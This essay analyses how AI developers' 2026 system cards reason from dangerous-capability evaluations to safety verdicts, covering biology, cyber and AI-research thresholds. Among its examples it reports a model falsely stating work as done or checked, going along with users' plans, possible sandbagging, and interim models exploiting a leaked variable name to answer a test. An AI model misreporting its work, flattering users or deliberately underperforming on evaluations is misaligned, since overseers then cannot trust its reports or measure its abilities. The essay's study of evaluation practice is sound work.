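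The chat records fit the first account better. People got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. In the cloning task, however, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and people using models asked for the correct ones no more often than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show careful handwork. These explanations came after the results, but they lead to different predictions. If novices can't spot errors, more accurate models should help them a lot even without extra training, whereas if the problem is how they use the models, training should help even when the models stay the same.

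The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants had Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 from the start, and GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Evaluators can run a benchmark on a new model in days, but this trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months later, so a developer deciding on a release will usually have only the benchmark score. The trial can still help developers interpret that score, because it shows roughly how much uplift models with mid-2025 scores gave. Nobody has yet measured how much uplift a model scoring well above that range gives in a laboratory.

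## How each form of inference shapes evaluation reports

Most people who rely on an evaluation never run the tests or see the transcripts. They have only the report, such as a developer's system card or an outside assessment. To let them check her conclusion, the evaluator has to record different things depending on whether she relied on prediction or explanation.

### What a report should contain

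| | Predictive inference | Explanatory inference |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded before the test | The hypothesis, the score expected from a capable model, the threshold, and the rule for when to stop improving elicitation | A first list of things that could cause a low or high score |
| Reported afterwards | The result of every test, including those that point the other way | Which tasks the model solved, what the transcripts show, and what changed when the evaluator varied the settings |
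| Reason for the conclusion | The score would be very improbable if the conclusion were false | The conclusion accounts for details that its rivals don't, with a reason for rejecting each rival |
| Main doubt for the reader | An auxiliary assumption may be false | The true explanation may be missing from the list |

A predictive argument is weakened most when a developer leaves out tests. Suppose a capable model has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one suite. If the developer runs five independent suites and reports only the lowest result, the chance of a misleadingly low score rises to 23%. A reader who doesn't know about the other four suites can't correct for this. An explanatory argument is weakened more when the report gives only totals, because readers can't tell whether the model failed the hardest tasks or the ones with a broken tool.

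The evaluator whose model solved 4 of 20 network-attack tasks could write a predictive conclusion like this:

> Before testing, we recorded that a model able to take over a defended network should solve about half of these tasks, and that we would reject the hypothesis that the tested model has this ability if it solved 4 or fewer. A model with this ability would score that low about once in 170 runs. The tested model solved 4. We ran no other tests of this capability and stopped improving our prompts at the point we had set beforehand. We conclude that the model can't take over a defended network, assuming the tools worked and the model attempted the tasks.

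An explanatory conclusion would read differently:

> The model solved the four tasks that human experts finish fastest. It refused three others, and a version without refusal training solved one of those. An expert with the model's tools solved every task except one, which is impossible because a server never starts. The model's score stayed the same when we changed the stated consequences of a high score. Limited skill explains these results better than weak tools or sandbagging, although a model that deliberately failed the longest tasks would produce the same results.

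The first conclusion doesn't account for the broken task and the refusal. The second omits how many tasks a capable model would have solved, so a reader can't tell whether limited skill means too little skill to be dangerous. With the two combined, the corrected score is 5 out of 19, and a capable model would score that low with probability 0.03, about five times the original figure.

### Significant help, but no crossed threshold

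In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) assesses both against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic treats the model as having reached this threshold. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

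Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 doesn't cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thinks the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These claims are compatible because a model can make a team of experts faster and more likely to succeed without replacing an expert the team lacks.

The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise on crop disease. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

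This suggests that the model made up for missing expertise, but the exercise was small. If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show that the generalists would have lost without it.

However, Anthropic lists two weaknesses as the most disqualifying. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were genuinely new. It also showed poor judgment, making overly optimistic plans and tending to go along with whatever the user proposed. Anthropic's reasoning can be read as explanatory inference, since a model that is excellent at well-defined tasks but weak at ideas and judgment would produce both the high scores and the failures.

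To reach its verdict from there, Anthropic has to assume, without defending the assumption, that these weaknesses would stop the model from replacing a specialist even in a team whose other members have ideas and judgment of their own. The second weakness may also be partly a tendency rather than a limit on capability, since the model sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. A team that asked it to criticise every plan first might get more out of it. However, reviewers found that it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors, which is evidence for a limit on capability. Anthropic expects better prompts and software to fix some other weaknesses, such as invented citations, but doesn't explain why these two would remain.

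Anthropic also gives the high scores less weight because AI systems tend to do worse in real use than on well-defined tests. That may be a good reason to distrust high scores in general, but it isn't evidence that this model falls short. Anthropic also couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

Anthropic also used an explanation to dismiss one low score. On a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, while the earlier Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps that earn marks. This is plausible and would be easy to test by asking the model to write out every step, but Anthropic reports no such test.

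The verdict on CB-2 made less difference than it might have, because Anthropic added new restrictions on advanced biology to Fable 5 anyway.

### A prediction about the pace of AI research

Anthropic's argument about AI research relies more openly on prediction. Its threshold is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. To check for such a speedup, Anthropic tracks an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Mythos Preview had jumped above the index's long-term trend in April 2026. Anthropic reasons that if that jump had been the start of compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the trend. Mythos 5 was above the trend by about the same amount, so Anthropic rejects the hypothesis.

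The form of the argument is good, but the test may not have been sensitive enough. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4, and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9. If the gain over those two months had been twice as large, the score would have been 163.7, still inside the interval. The interval may overstate the uncertainty, since a quirk in the benchmarks would probably affect both models alike. But Anthropic gives no interval for the difference between them, so readers can't tell how likely the test was to detect faster progress. Anthropic also relies on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, and publishes only some of them.

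Anthropic gives more weight to its daily use of the model, and it says the model doesn't seem close to replacing its researchers. In 41 of 886 sampled uses, Mythos 5 stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case it called a software release healthy after looking for only one kind of error, then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. These examples let readers judge what kind of mistake the model makes, but they would be more informative if Anthropic had also counted how often its engineers make such mistakes.

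Earlier Anthropic reports relied on automated research tasks. If a model failed them, Anthropic could be confident that it lacked skills needed to speed up research much. Mythos 5 exceeds the human thresholds on all but one of these tasks, and Anthropic no longer uses them to make this judgment. Anthropic also found a fault in one task, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Past runs had used whatever type of processor was available. On fixed hardware, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times. Anyone who had compared the earlier scores was relying on the false auxiliary assumption that the runs used the same type of processor.

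METR ran an outside check of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities, but couldn't. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend and information from Anthropic. Anthropic calls this consistent with its own conclusion, which it is, but a test that didn't find the model's limit would also be consistent with a more capable model.

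### Conclusions borrowed from a stronger model

A developer with many models can avoid some of this work by comparing them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't cross the AI research threshold because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise begins its risk assessment by noting that the model isn't more capable overall than Fable 5.

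This is a predictive argument. If Sonnet 5 had the capability, the stronger Mythos 5 would too, and Anthropic has judged that Mythos 5 doesn't. However, a mistake about Mythos 5 would also remove the support for the later verdicts. The argument also assumes that models that score higher on the tests have more of the dangerous capability.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, finds the comparison reasonable provided that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. They could, because Anthropic's threshold refers to competitive cost, so a cheap model might cross it when an equally skilled but expensive one doesn't. He also complains that the autonomy tests are saturated and that the verdicts now depend on "vibes". That seems a little harsh given the 886 documented uses, but the verdict does rest mainly on Anthropic staff's judgment of the model.

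Borrowing doesn't help with a developer's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a model that advances the frontier, so Anthropic had no stronger model to compare it with.

### Two biology verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies more on numerical thresholds. A model reaches the High level for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI compared Astra with human experts on four tests and counted refusals as successes.

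| Test | Score as answered | Score counting refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would have exceeded only two. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test correctly, and the adjustment counts the 16 it refused as correct too. If Astra had instead answered those 16 as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, which is still above the threshold.

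OpenAI didn't conclude that the low score on published protocols ruled out the High level, as it would have if it thought every High model would exceed all four thresholds. It therefore seems to treat these tests as indications, whereas it called strong results on all three cyber tests for GPT-5.3-Codex necessary. OpenAI adds that laboratory studies of uplift may change its conclusion. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests they could, since access to high-scoring models didn't measurably help novices finish the core tasks.

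A model reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person. Astra scored below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's new tests for this level, and OpenAI concludes that it doesn't need to treat the model as Critical. The argument has the same form as the inability template, and it depends on the premise that a Critical model would have exceeded at least one threshold.

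OpenAI partly defends this premise for a test on predicting how mutations affect a human protein. It argues that prediction is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that predicts badly probably has limited ability to design. This is sensible for a model working alone, but an expert could use specialised software for the predictions and ask the model for help with something else. OpenAI also names creative ideation as a likely bottleneck, and none of the four tests measures it.

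OpenAI says that setting thresholds was difficult for three of the four tests. It based these thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to revise them. Astra missed some by a wide margin, scoring 0.40 on the protein test against a threshold of 0.60. It came closest when predicting whether altered virus shells will package their contents, with a score of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

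Anthropic used a related test from the same company, Dyno Therapeutics, and interpreted it very differently. Anthropic would consider a result notable if the model beat ESM-2, a simple protein model, without using it. Mythos 5 did so and also coped well with misleading training data. Anthropic listed its performance among the strongest evidence that the model might have reached CB-2. Astra also beat ESM-2 on OpenAI's version, by 0.528 to 0.288, but OpenAI counted the result as falling short. The two versions supply different data and use different scoring, so the scores aren't comparable. Still, a reader of only one report might not realise how much the interpretation depends on the developer's threshold.

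Astra scored 0% on an older test that OpenAI is retiring. Each task offers five candidate proteins, only one of which binds to the target. Random picks should be right about 20% of the time, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a zero. OpenAI hadn't told the model how many candidates bind, and perhaps it rejected all of them or chose several. OpenAI doesn't explain the zero, but it read the transcripts and found another fault in the test. Some interim versions of the model had worked out that only one candidate was correct, because a variable's name included "single_true".

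### How Astra reached the Critical cyber level

OpenAI's wording about Astra's cyber capabilities changed in less than four weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. On August 18, it referred in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" that level. On September 1, it assigned Astra the Critical level.

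A model is Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI reported in September that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. Because contamination could have explained that score, OpenAI also ran its test on 20 newer browser flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two further, undisclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

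These results are strong evidence of the capability, because a model without it would be very unlikely to produce them, and a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But they don't quite match the definition, because the first criterion requires "many" systems and OpenAI describes successes against a browser and an operating system. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts who led the assessments contributed. Its conclusion assumes, without saying so, that Astra would do as well against other hardened systems without the experts' help. This may well be true, and if it isn't, the error is on the safe side, since the conclusion leads to more safeguards.

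### Why "cannot rule out" is a decision rule

Unlike the September announcement, the August one said that OpenAI couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. A developer that had run no tests could truthfully say the same, so the phrase doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is or which hypothesis it favours. It does have practical consequences. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

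So "cannot rule out" is best understood as part of a rule for acting under uncertainty, which is to apply the safeguards unless the evidence makes the capability sufficiently improbable. How improbable depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the loss from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. Safeguards are worth applying if

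p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

If L is 100 times C, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever p is above about 1%. If L is only four times C, the threshold is 20%. In the 20-task example, an evaluator who started at even odds and allowed a 10% chance of failed elicitation ended up with p at 13%. That is above the first threshold but below the second, so she can rule out the capability only in the second case, although the scores are the same in both.

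Philosophers discuss this dependence in terms of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists need more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Under Jeffrey's proposal, an evaluator would report 13% and a developer or government would decide what to do about it.

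That division of labour seems worth aiming for, but it can't be complete. Heather Douglas pointed out that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion, for example when they decide whether a borderline growth in a rat's liver counts as cancer. Evaluators face it too when they decide how to score a refusal. When OpenAI counted Astra's 16 unanswered questions as successes, it had already chosen to risk overestimating Astra's capabilities rather than underestimating them.

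The consequences of error also explain why a developer might use more than one threshold. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels and looks more closely at any model that reaches an alert threshold. In the 20-task example, an alert threshold of 5 would flag 99% of capable models, but also 37% of models without the capability. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the only consequence is another month of testing. A threshold of 10 would raise hardly any false alarms but miss 41% of the capable models.

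Where the burden of proof lies affects how carefully developers test. If a model gets safeguards only after someone demonstrates the capability, a developer can avoid them by testing badly. If a model gets safeguards unless the developer rules the capability out, poor tests lead to more safeguards, so the developer has a reason to test well. But the developer can also accept the safeguards and stop investigating. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the required protections. This saves effort, but outsiders then know less about how close the model is to the next level.

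False alarms also harm people. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, including for people who look for flaws to fix them. A developer also has a reason to set the required probability higher than the public would want, because it bears much of the loss from delaying a release, while the public would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. Readers can't check whether a developer has done this unless it publishes the figure, and OpenAI's August announcement didn't include one.

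### Do the reports explain their conclusions?

One complaint about developers' reports in 2025 was that they gave scores and a verdict without explaining how the scores led to the verdict. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why the model still fell below the High level. Google DeepMind gave multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so the comparison didn't settle whether Sonnet 4 was dangerous too.

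The 2026 reports are better. Anthropic sets out the evidence for and against CB-2 and names the weaknesses that determined its conclusion. OpenAI gives a threshold for each biology test and says where it came from. Even the comparisons between models have improved, because Anthropic now compares Sonnet 5 with a stronger model it had judged to be below the threshold.

The part of the complaint about changing one's mind still applies. In Anthropic's crop disease exercise, generalists with the model had already outperformed specialists, and Anthropic doesn't say what result would have crossed CB-2. OpenAI does say what scores would have mattered, but gives little reason to think a model scoring 0.60 on the protein test would be much more dangerous than one scoring 0.55.

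Developers may omit some details deliberately, since a full account of how a model's weapons capabilities were tested could help someone build a weapon. That risk is a weaker reason to omit the reasoning behind a conclusion. Anthropic described its model's decisive weaknesses in biology without giving instructions for making a weapon.

### Proposals for better reports

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For an existing model they name three:

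- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous ones.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities.

They add seven for forecasts about future models. One is that certain precursor skills always appear before the dangerous capability. Another is that the gap between them is large enough for evaluators to notice the precursors and stop in time. (Apollo Research's later finding that its precursor tests were poor predictors of scheming scores shows why such assumptions need checking.)

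These are mostly the auxiliary assumptions of a predictive argument, so the proposal suits inability claims well. The 2026 reports would only partly meet it. For example, OpenAI states in its biology section that its evaluations give a lower bound on capabilities, but then uses low scores to conclude that Astra isn't Critical. To justify its assumptions, OpenAI would need to explain why better elicitation wouldn't have raised the scores past the thresholds. It could point to the helpful-only version, which performed about as well as Astra on the new tests, but that comparison only addresses whether refusals lowered the scores.

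Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions are very probably true. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, so their rule, taken literally, could halt most frontier development regardless of evaluation scores. Supporters may see that as the right response to ignorance. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still require the list of assumptions and make the safeguards stricter as the justifications get weaker.

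Two other proposals address different gaps. STREAM, a reporting standard that began with chemical and biological tests, covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it, and how the results informed decisions. This helps outsiders check either form of inference. Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card, which records the theory behind a score, is most useful for explanatory arguments. A developer could follow both and still choose a bad threshold, but critics could show the mistake more easily. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case could identify its weak steps because DeepMind had written out the argument.

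An easier improvement would be for each report to state what results would have led to the opposite verdict, ideally before testing begins. Anthropic could have said how many generalist teams would need to win, and by how much.

However, declared assumptions and thresholds only cover problems that someone has thought of. By reading the transcripts, OpenAI found that a variable name gave away the number of correct answers, which nobody would have thought to rule out in advance.
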